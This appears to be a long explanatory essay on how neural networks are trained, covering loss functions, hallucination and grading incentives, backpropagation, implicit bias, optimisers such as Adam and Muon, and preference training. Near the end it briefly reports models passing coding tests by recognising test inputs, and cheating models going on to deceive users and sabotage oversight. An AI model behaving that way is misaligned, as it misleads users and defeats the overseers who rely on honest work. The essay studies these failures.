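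*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) compares training to the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science, in which researchers reject hypotheses that conflict with the evidence. Training likewise rejects prediction rules in favour of ones with a lower loss. For Popper, surviving tests doesn't prove a hypothesis. Similarly, a trained network's low loss counts against many mechanisms, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the one its makers had in mind.

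In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude from this that gradient descent strengthens whatever mechanism most easily produces high-scoring behaviour. In their example, "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit a chatbot's training data equally well. This holds whenever the human can't tell the difference, but if raters check some answers and mark down the pleasing falsehoods, the data no longer fits both targets equally well. Developers can therefore reduce the ambiguity, though no finite set of examples removes it entirely.

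### Why language models make things up

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way developers train and grade the models. Three of the four work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

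The argument about pretraining starts from the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and they prove that

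rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with the share of real text that consists of those statements.

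The loss function matters because it makes δ, the gap between the two quantities, small. If the gap were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the cross-entropy, so a well-trained model should already have closed most of it. A model that always output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict text terribly and rank near the bottom on cross-entropy.

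Some facts also follow no pattern. A model has no basis for judging a stranger's birthday unless the training data contain it, so the misclassification rate for such facts is high. To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They assume that the training text contains no errors, and their proof doesn't depend on the transformer architecture.

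Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess made with 10% confidence earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit at best. They propose stating a confidence target t in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess made with 80% confidence earns 0.2 points on average, while one made with 60% confidence loses 0.6.

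The first half of this argument is a theorem, and measurements of GPT-4 fit it, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The second half rests on how benchmarks work, and Kalai and colleagues don't show that changing the grading changes the model. Wei and colleagues come closer to showing that. They trained the same model with the same method under two rewards. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and the ternary reward gave 0 for abstaining. These are the averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with access to retrieved documents:

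| | Correct | False | Abstained (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Changing one number in the reward cut false answers by more than half, at the cost of about eight points of accuracy.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer architecture, which has no internal representation of what it knows and so no basis for deciding when to abstain. On their view, only an external fact-checking system can eliminate it. The results in the table are evidence against their claim about abstaining. If the ternary network had abstained at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 52.2% to about 33%. It fell only to 44.4%, so most of the answers the network withheld must have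 been wrong. Their doubt that better incentives can remove every falsehood is better supported, since almost a fifth of the answers were still false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly maintains that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but a model that abstained whenever it might be wrong would not be much use.

It is also hard to separate what a model can't do from what its training rewarded. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them empirically. In a pre-registered study of 900 questions, he found that post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the three original base models. However, he had predicted that the increase from post-training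 would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The results could also be explained by models simply obeying the request for sources. He concludes that the reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, which seems right, since he did not vary the reward.

Right-or-wrong scoring can avoid encouraging guessing if it doesn't penalise a model for admitting ignorance. The usual grading counts such an admission as a failure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) instead used a binary reward that penalised any contradiction with retrieved documents, which a model does not incur by saying it doesn't know. This reward reduced hallucination more than any other method in the comparison.

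Wei Xing does not dispute the diagnosis, but in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* he argues that the remedy, confidence thresholds, would make chatbots worse to use. If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to keep some of the guessing. Hallucination is currently a by-product, since nobody set out to produce false birthdays. A developer who understood the cause and kept the grading anyway would still not be aiming at falsehoods, but would have reason to expect them.

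### Picking a loss in practice

An engineer needs a loss she can measure on millions of examples. It is easy to check whether a model predicted the next token, because the text contains the answer, but much harder to check whether a citation exists, because someone has to look it up. Naboulsi notes that most training pipelines skip this step.

The loss also needs a gradient that can guide training. Accuracy is easy to measure and often close to what people want, but a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy falls whenever the probability of the right category rises. If that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while another category stays ahead at 0.50, accuracy doesn't change but the loss falls from 1.20 to 1.05. Engineers therefore often train on cross-entropy and judge the finished network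 by its accuracy. When only a score for the whole answer is available, they can use a policy gradient, which needs many sampled answers and gives a noisier signal.

Finally, the loss should closely match the purpose of the prediction. If predicting too little delay is nine times as bad per minute as predicting too much, the engineer can multiply the errors from predicting too little by nine. The total for the three days is then 2c + 9(10 − c), which is smallest when the prediction c is 10. The same three delays now have three different best predictions, depending on what the engineer wants the prediction for.

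A poor choice of loss function often causes recognisable faults in the trained network. Networks trained with squared error to enlarge photographs tend to produce blurry pictures, because when an edge could be in either of two places, averaging the two possibilities minimises the expected error but smears the edge. If only one scan in a thousand shows a tumour, a loss that counts all mistakes equally can produce a network that almost never reports a tumour and is still 99.9% accurate.

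*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in the ternary reward that had worked well for Wei and colleagues. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contained only errors and abstentions. Abstaining had the higher reward in every such group, so the network learned to abstain before it had learned to answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ended up abstaining on 83% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Gao and colleagues instead rewarded abstaining only when none of the sampled answers was correct, and started with a stage that mostly rewarded correct answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same test, this gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% false answers, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed ternary reward.

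Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a false answer is. Wei and colleagues' measure subtracts the share of false answers from the share of correct ones, so one error cancels one correct answer. On this measure, Gao and colleagues' reward leads 26.0 to 23.4. If an error cancelled two correct answers, it would trail 9.3 to 11.9. A doctor and a quiz player could reasonably disagree about which network is better, and training can't settle that disagreement.

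### Losses that programs found

Programs can search for loss functions much as they search for architectures. Santiago Gonzalez and Risto Miikkulainen did this in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2019). Their program assembled formulas from simple operations such as logarithms and division, trained networks on handwritten digits with each formula, and recombined the most successful ones. It found a formula, which they named the Baikal loss, that gave higher accuracy than cross-entropy.

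With two categories and a probability p on the correct one, the formula amounts to −log p + 1/p − log(1 − p). Unlike cross-entropy, which is lowest when p is 1, this loss is lowest when p is about 0.71 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen suggest that it works by discouraging networks from becoming too confident about their training examples. A person could have designed a loss for that reason, but in this case the explanation came after the formula.

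In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and colleagues had a language model write candidate loss functions as code. A program trained other language models with them, and the first model received the scores before making its next proposal. One of the best candidates blended two familiar losses.

These searches only compare finished networks, so the measure a person chooses does not need a gradient. The person can use accuracy itself and leave the program to find a loss that gradient descent can use to reach high accuracy.

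## Computing the weights: backpropagation and the optimiser

Trying candidates and comparing their scores can work for a loss function with a handful of terms, but it is far too slow for the weights of a large network. Measuring by trial how each of n weights affects the loss takes n + 1 runs of the network, one with the weights unchanged and one with each weight nudged. With a trillion weights, a single small improvement would take about a trillion runs. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass, from input to output, and one backward pass that applies the chain rule of calculus at every operation.

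Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) quotes the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe's estimate that computing a function together with its gradient usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the function alone. For formulas that contain only sums and products, Griewank's own figure is three times as many multiplications. Neither ratio grows with the number of weights. The drawback is that the method uses more memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward run.

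Backpropagation speeds up training but doesn't influence which weights training reaches. The architecture, the loss, the data and the current weights already determine the gradient, and a slower method would compute the same gradient apart from rounding. Backpropagation may be the most thoroughly designed part of training, since people specified every step and can say why it is there.

### An idea with several inventors

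Seppo Linnainmaa, then a student in Helsinki, had the idea for backpropagation in 1970 while studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. He needed to know how much the final result changes when any intermediate number changes slightly. Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Linnainmaa's master's thesis of that year with what was apparently the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation for networks of any shape, although the thesis did not mention neural networks. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa never promoted the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and a researcher modelling chemical processes had used it about five years earlier.

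Paul Werbos discussed using backpropagation in neural networks in 1974 and, to Schmidhuber's knowledge, described the first efficient application to them in 1981. David Parker and Yann LeCun had their own versions by 1985. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that the group that made backpropagation famous learned of Parker's work only after discovering the method itself. These independent inventions are less surprising given that the method follows from the chain rule, which Leibniz had by 1676.

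### Features that nobody programmed

That group's best-known paper is *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). In 2023, Hinton told *60 Minutes* that people had not designed such networks. The paper's main claim was that during training the hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs, "come to represent important features of the task domain". Whoever sets the task specifies what the outputs should be, but not what the hidden units should represent.

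One of their networks had six inputs, each on or off, and was trained to detect whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. Training began with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and went through all 64 patterns 1,425 times. At the end, the weights from mirrored inputs cancelled each other. In one hidden unit they were 14.2 and −14.2 for the outermost pair, −3.6 and 3.6 for the next pair, and 7.2 and −7.2 for the innermost. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed.

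A symmetrical pattern therefore gives both hidden units a total of zero, and their negative biases keep them off. Any other pattern switches one of them on, which suppresses the output. This works only if two different halves never cancel. They never do, because the sizes of the weights are close to the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible halves gives a different total, just as each selection from 1, 2 and 4 has a different sum, from 0 to 7.

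An engineer building a symmetry detector by hand might well use the same method, but she could explain it in advance, whereas Rumelhart and colleagues explained it after training had found it. Nobody chose which pair of inputs would get which size of weight, either. Every order works equally well, and the outermost pair got the largest weights because of the random starting weights.

Another network learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the right relatives. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate nationality or age. These units fed into six hidden units. After training, one hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network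 had trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the other four right.

The test used only four facts, and "generation" is the researchers' interpretation of a set of weights. They had also added weight decay to make the weights easier to interpret, so they intended some of the tidiness. The network needed shared features partly because of its architecture, since six units are too few to give each of 24 people a separate one. But nobody set out to create a unit for generations, so it is a by-product like the 1 : 2 : 4 ratio.

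### One training step by hand

Two weights are enough to show how backpropagation passes through a hidden unit. Let

output = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x)

with x = 2 and a correct output of 1. Both weights start at 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error (the half cancels a factor of 2 in the gradient). On the forward run, the hidden unit receives 0.5 × 2 = 1. ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the output is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The loss is ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

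The backward pass computes how fast the loss changes with each quantity, starting from the output:

| Quantity | Current value | Change in loss per unit of change |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 |
| Hidden unit | 1 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | −0.25 × 2 = −0.5 |

Raising w₂ raises the output at a rate equal to the hidden unit's value, 1, so the computer multiplies −0.5 by 1. Raising the hidden unit's value raises the output at a rate of w₂, so the computer multiplies −0.5 by w₂ to get −0.25. Raising w₁ raises the hidden unit's value at a rate of x, because ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive totals, so the computer multiplies −0.25 by x. If the hidden unit had a thousand incoming weights, the computer would work out the −0.25 once and then need only one multiplication for each weight, and this reuse keeps the amount of computation small.

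Both gradients are −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.05 to each weight, and both become 0.55. The output rises to 0.605 and the loss falls to 0.078.

### A curve of equally good weights

For positive weights, the output is 2w₁w₂. The loss is therefore zero for every pair of positive weights with a product of 0.5, including (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (5, 0.1). These pairs form a curve when plotted.

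Where training ends on the curve depends on the starting weights. If e is the error, the output minus the correct answer, then the gradient for w₁ is 2ew₂ and the gradient for w₂ is 2ew₁. If the steps are very small, w₁² changes at the rate 2w₁ × (−2ew₂), and w₂² changes at the rate 2w₂ × (−2ew₁). Both equal −4ew₁w₂, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant throughout training.

If the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), this difference is zero, so training ends where they are equal, at (0.707, 0.707). If they start at (1, 0.1), the difference is 0.99, and training ends near (1.095, 0.457). The loss determines the curve, and the starting weights determine where on it training ends. Nobody chose the value 1.095, and even someone who picked (1, 0.1) on purpose would have to solve an equation to find out where training would end.

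Training from some starting weights never reduces the loss. At (−0.5, 0.5), the hidden unit outputs 0 and both gradients are zero, so the loss stays at 0.5. Critics of neural networks long worried that training would get stuck at poor solutions. Rumelhart and colleagues saw this only in networks with barely enough connections for their task, and suggested that a few extra connections give training a way around such obstacles.

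The step size also affects where training ends. With a step size of 0.1, each update slightly shrinks w₁² − w₂², and the start at (1, 0.1) leads to about (1.080, 0.463). Training with this step size can settle only on the flatter part of the curve, where small changes in the weights change the output less. At (5, 0.1), for example, the loss is zero, but if w₂ changes to 0.11, the output becomes 1.1 and the next step takes w₂ down to about 0.01. The output is then about 0.1, so the error has grown from 0.1 to about 0.9.

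Many researchers think that flat solutions also do better on new data. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) recounts one argument that the noise from training on small random batches of examples keeps a network out of narrow solutions. It also mentions a dispute about whether flatness is well defined. The two-weight network shows why, since its flat and steep solutions are the same function. Every pair on the curve outputs half of any positive input and zero for any negative one.

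### Equal losses, different behaviour

With more than one input, solutions with the same loss can behave differently. Suppose a shopper buys 1 kg of apples and 2 kg of pears for €5, and a network has to learn the price per kilo of each. Its output is a × apples + b × pears, so every pair with a + 2b = 5 gives the correct total. If both prices start at zero, gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a, because the shopper bought twice the weight of pears. It ends at €1 per kilo for apples and €2 for pears. Of all the pairs that give the correct total, this one has the smallest sum of squares.

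The guess that pears cost more comes from the procedure, not from anything on the receipt. Researchers call such a preference among equally good solutions implicit bias. An engineer can add a penalty for large weights to the loss, but here she gets small weights without one.

An experiment with random labels made implicit bias a central topic of research. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels on photographs from ten categories with random ones. Gradient descent fitted the random labels perfectly with the same settings used for the true labels. On new images the networks were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing.

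A low loss alone therefore cannot explain why networks usually do well on new data. A network that can memorise noise can presumably fit 50,000 correctly labelled photographs together with 10,000 others whose labels are drawn at random from ten classes. Its weights would then classify the first 50,000 perfectly but get only one in ten of the others right, which is no better than chance. Ordinary training on the 50,000 alone somehow avoids such weights, even though their loss on those photographs is as low as that of any others.

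*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label results count against a traditional explanation of generalisation, that the network can only represent fairly simple rules, because such a network should have failed to fit the noise. Penalties such as weight decay don't explain generalisation either, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks often generalised well without them. Many researchers concluded that gradient descent itself favours solutions that generalise, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) recounts.

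### The widest gap

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a result of this kind for a single layer. A simple example is a set of red and blue dots on a sheet of paper that a straight line can separate. Many lines would work, and training with cross-entropy selects one. Once every dot is on the correct side, doubling all the weights raises every correct probability, so the loss keeps falling and never reaches a minimum. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles, and so does the line. It ends in the middle of the widest empty strip between the two colours, a position called the maximum-margin solution.

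*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that, in this case, gradient descent approaches the same line from any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough. In the two-weight network, by contrast, the starting weights determined the final values. How much the random seed affects the result therefore depends on the architecture and the loss.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result in 2020 to deeper networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. For example, doubling both weights in the two-weight network quadruples its output. *Position* (2026) describes their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, in which the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

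Margins may also explain the 1 : 2 : 4 ratio of the weights in the symmetry network. Suppose the totals for any two different halves must be at least 1 apart. The weights 1, 2 and 4 achieve this with the smallest sum of squares, 21. The other possible kind of solution, such as 2, 3 and 4, has a sum of at least 29. The theorem doesn't cover that network, which used squared error and a different function in its units, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, the ratio came from a tendency of gradient descent that nobody described for networks until decades later.

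### Guessing the weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, doubted that gradient descent is what makes trained networks accurate on new examples. They drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training example correctly. Networks found this way were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, and so were networks found by another method that used no gradients.

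The comparison covers only small training sets, because guessing becomes infeasible as the set grows. If each guess were like tossing a coin for every example, fitting ten examples with two categories would take about a thousand attempts, and fitting a hundred would take about 10³⁰. For small training sets, though, the experiment is strong evidence that networks can generalise without gradient descent, since random guessing has no built-in bias towards small weights or wide margins.

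*Deep lifts* now gives a mathematical reason. Suppose a small network with w units per layer and d layers can produce the right answers. A larger network, with W units per layer and D layers, can contain a copy of it in an enormous number of ways, because most of the other weights can take many values without disturbing the copy. A setting of the weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data is therefore likely to contain such a copy. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with w × d × W × D. If w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 20, this product is 600,000, while the large network has about 20 million weights.

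Unlike earlier results of this kind, the theorem covers networks of any depth with continuous weights, and a version of it allows for some wrong labels. It still assumes that a small network can explain the data, and we don't know whether one can for a task like "continue this paragraph sensibly". In some experiments with few training examples, extra width helped gradient descent but not random guessing, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Still, an engineer who chooses a large ReLU network seems to have made many simple solutions likely before she chooses how to search for one.

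### SGD, Adam and Muon

An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest in common use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and subtracts a fixed multiple of it from the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues improved on plain gradient descent by adding 0.9 times the previous weight change to each new one. Most modern optimisers include some form of this method, called momentum.

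Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and changes the weight by

−(step size) × m / √v

If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m is 0.001, √v is 0.001 and the ratio is 1. If the gradient is always 1,000, the ratio is also 1. So when gradients are steady, Adam moves every weight by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the gradient. (In practice, engineers add a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero.)

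Muon treats the weights between two layers as a matrix, a grid with a row for each unit and a column for each input. It rescales the whole matrix of averaged gradients so that the update is equally strong in every direction. A small example makes the difference clear. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, and the gradient is steady, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Leaving out the step size and the minus sign, the three optimisers make these updates:

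| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Effect when both inputs rise together | Effect when one rises and the other falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

SGD mostly changes how the layer responds to the stronger pattern, in which the inputs rise together. In this example, Adam changes only that response. Muon changes the response to both patterns equally.

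These rules lead to different solutions even in tiny networks. In the fruit example, Adam with very small steps raises both prices at the same rate and ends at €1.67 for each. For a kilo of apples, the network trained with SGD outputs €1 and the one trained with Adam outputs €1.67, though both fit the receipt. In the two-weight network, Adam with very small steps keeps w₁ − w₂ constant instead of w₁² − w₂², and from (1, 0.1) it reaches about (1.288, 0.388).

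A similar result holds for margins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that each optimiser favours the widest margin by its own measure of the size of the weights. That measure is the sum of squares for gradient descent and the largest single weight for Adam. For Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), it is the most that a matrix can stretch any input. The proof for Adam leaves out the tiny constant. It also requires that the step size shrink over time and that the units be smooth, which excludes ReLU because of its kink.

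### Optimisers that change the kind of solution

Engineers usually choose an optimiser because it trains quickly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) observes that Adam has long been the default choice and that Muon has recently joined it. Pascanu and colleagues think engineers should also ask what else the choice affects, which few do. The architecture determines which functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and they call these functions realisable. Only some of them are reachable, meaning that a given optimiser can get to them from the starting weights. For example, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time can in principle carry out any computation, but the gradient may vanish on the way to some of the weights this requires, so training never finds them.

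Their experiments compare SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Small networks with one hidden layer learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, first with one shuffle, then with a second and a third. All three optimisers started from the same weights. Averaged over ten starts, the networks trained with Shampoo performed best after learning all three tasks, because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their hidden units also varied in fewer independent ways, which may leave more room for later tasks.

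In another test, a network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, even with a smaller step size. With Shampoo, it kept some accuracy on the earlier pairs. The networks are very small, and Pascanu and colleagues present the results as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. But starting the networks identically is a good control because it leaves the optimiser as the main difference.

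An engineer can also choose an optimiser for the solutions it favours. Pascanu and colleagues describe one that multiplies each gradient by a power of the weight's size, so that weights near zero hardly move. The network comes to rely on a few large weights, and the engineer can delete most of the others with little loss of accuracy. If the power is two, the two-weight network keeps the ratio of its weights constant, and weights that start at (1, 0.1) end at (2.236, 0.224). Training is slower and harder to tune, but the engineer gets the sparse network she intended. If she had picked the optimiser for its speed, the same sparsity would have been a by-product.

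Pascanu and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that an engineer could get the same effect by rewriting the architecture, as the original version of this sparsity method did. They accept this, but point out that someone adapting a large finished model can no longer change its architecture but can still choose how to train it further. The second objection, which resembles Sutton's bitter lesson, is that people should let a network discover such properties from data. They answer that every optimiser has some bias, so engineers might as well know which one they are using. That seems right, though it doesn't show that people are good at picking the bias a task needs.

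Two papers that disagree about Muon illustrate the difficulty. *To Use or not to Use Muon* argues that networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple, dominant patterns first, whereas those trained with Muon learn all patterns at the same time, and reports that this was a disadvantage for Muon in experiments on a small transformer. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) is more favourable to Muon, but compares it with Adam rather than SGD. Both could be right, because learning the dominant pattern first helps when that pattern also holds for new data and does harm when it is a shortcut.

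The choice of optimiser can also affect later training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* reports that fine-tuning a model with a different optimiser from the one used to pretrain it can give worse results, and suggests that the new updates disrupt structure the old ones left in the weights. The problem shrinks when engineers freeze the original weights and train only small additional matrices. An engineer who chose Adam for its speed may therefore have unintentionally limited what later engineers can do with the model.

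### Learning rules that machines found

People wrote SGD, Adam and Muon, but programs can also search for learning rules. AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, started with empty programs and basic mathematical operations. It made random changes to the programs and kept those that did best on small image-recognition tasks. The search eventually rediscovered backpropagation, producing a program that used it to train a two-layer network.

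Such searches are wasteful. *Structured mutation inspired by evolutionary theory enriches population performance and diversity* (2023) reports that most of the optimisers produced by a similar system, AutoLR, did not work at all. The good ones appeared early and did not improve, so the evolutionary search may have done little better than random search. *Optimising Optimisers with Push GP* (2019) had more varied results. Many of its optimisers moved through the space of solutions in ways unlike conventional methods. Most also worked on problems other than the one they had evolved for, which the paper calls "a fortunate bi-product".

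The best-known optimiser to come out of such a search is Lion, which another Google team published in 2023. The search began from AdamW, and the researchers then simplified the program it found. Lion keeps only one running average, m, and computes

change in weight = −(step size) × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

where g is the current gradient and the sign is +1 or −1. (Engineers usually add weight decay.) Every weight therefore moves by the same amount at every step, which Adam does only when gradients are steady. Dropping the second average also saves memory. The formula is short enough for a person to study, and the team could suggest a reason why it works, namely that taking the sign adds noise that helps with new data. The search had found the formula without that reason.

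A learning rule can also be too complicated to read. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards, the rule determines both what the agent learns to predict and how its weights change. Human-designed rules usually have the agent predict its future reward. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could find an alternative to predicting future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a much stronger system called DiscoRL.

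In DiscoRL the rule is itself a neural network. Each agent outputs numbers with no assigned meaning, and the rule network computes targets for these numbers and for the agent's choice of actions. The agent adjusts its weights to match the targets. A second level of training adjusts the rule network so that a population of agents earns more reward. The resulting rule outperformed every existing one on a standard set of Atari video games. The system had developed the rule on those same games, so the rule's success on benchmarks that played no part in its development, including the dungeon game NetHack, is better evidence that it is general. A version developed on a wider range of environments did better still.

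When the researchers examined the numbers without assigned meanings, they found that some predicted large rewards and others predicted how undecided the agent would soon be. Rumelhart and colleagues had also worked out afterwards what the units in their family-tree network represented, but here the numbers were part of how the agent learned. An engineer who uses this rule can't explain why it makes a particular change to a weight, as she could with SGD, and can say only that agents trained this way have earned more reward.

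## Choosing the training data and the feedback

A learning rule, whether a person wrote it or a program found it, works only with the examples and scores it receives. Developers get much of their control over a language model's behavior by choosing these examples and scores, but they write only a small part of the material themselves. They select most of it from text that other people wrote for other reasons, and existing models generate some of the rest.

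### Selecting text for pretraining

The text for pretraining a large model can contain trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read. Engineers therefore write rules, or train small classifiers, to discard duplicates, spam and other unwanted pages. They also decide how much of each kind of text to use. Suppose an engineer has 900 billion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of computer code. If the model trains on the web text once and the code three times, code makes up 300 of 1,200 billion tokens, or 25% of the training text instead of 10%.

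She specified the 25% because she wants a model that programs well, but she only intended that skill and didn't specify it. She didn't choose what the code looks like. Cross-entropy favours reproducing whatever is frequent in the text, so the model will also pick up common security mistakes.

Filtering the training data leaves a similar gap between what engineers intend and what the model learns. An engineer who wants a model that can't help anyone make a pathogen might discard every page that a classifier scores above a threshold she chooses. But the model may still piece the information together from ordinary biology textbooks.

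### Example answers and ratings

A pretrained model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources.

Someone who writes an example answer chooses every word of it, but doesn't specify how the model will answer other questions. If a thousand examples are polite and use American spelling, training on them encourages both, even if the writers intended only the politeness and never thought about the spelling.

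For ratings, people typically compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to output a number r for any answer, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits the choices people made. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 2 to 88%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has rated, and its scores serve as the reward in the policy-gradient method.

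Developers write the instructions for the raters, and the raters choose the better answer, but the comparisons don't record why they chose it. If correct answers also tend to sound confident, the reward model can predict the raters' choices fairly well by scoring how confident an answer sounds. The method has still worked well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

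### Written principles and task environments

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and explains why. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and these judgements replace human ratings in training the reward model. Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce example conversations.

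A document of written principles comes closer to specifying behaviour than ratings do, because its writers choose the words and give reasons for them. But the document influences the weights only through the examples and judgements based on it. A model may misapply a principle, and two principles may conflict in a case the writers didn't foresee.

When a program can check the result, engineers can build a task environment, such as a folder of faulty software with tests that the repaired version must pass. They specify the starting files, the tools the model may use and the tests. They intend a proper repair, but the model can also pass by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on coding problems also deceived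 users more often and sabotaged oversight.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Even a correct reward can leave the learned behaviour undetermined. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

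When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This was only slightly better than a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, which got the coin 55.50% of the time because it was often in the way.

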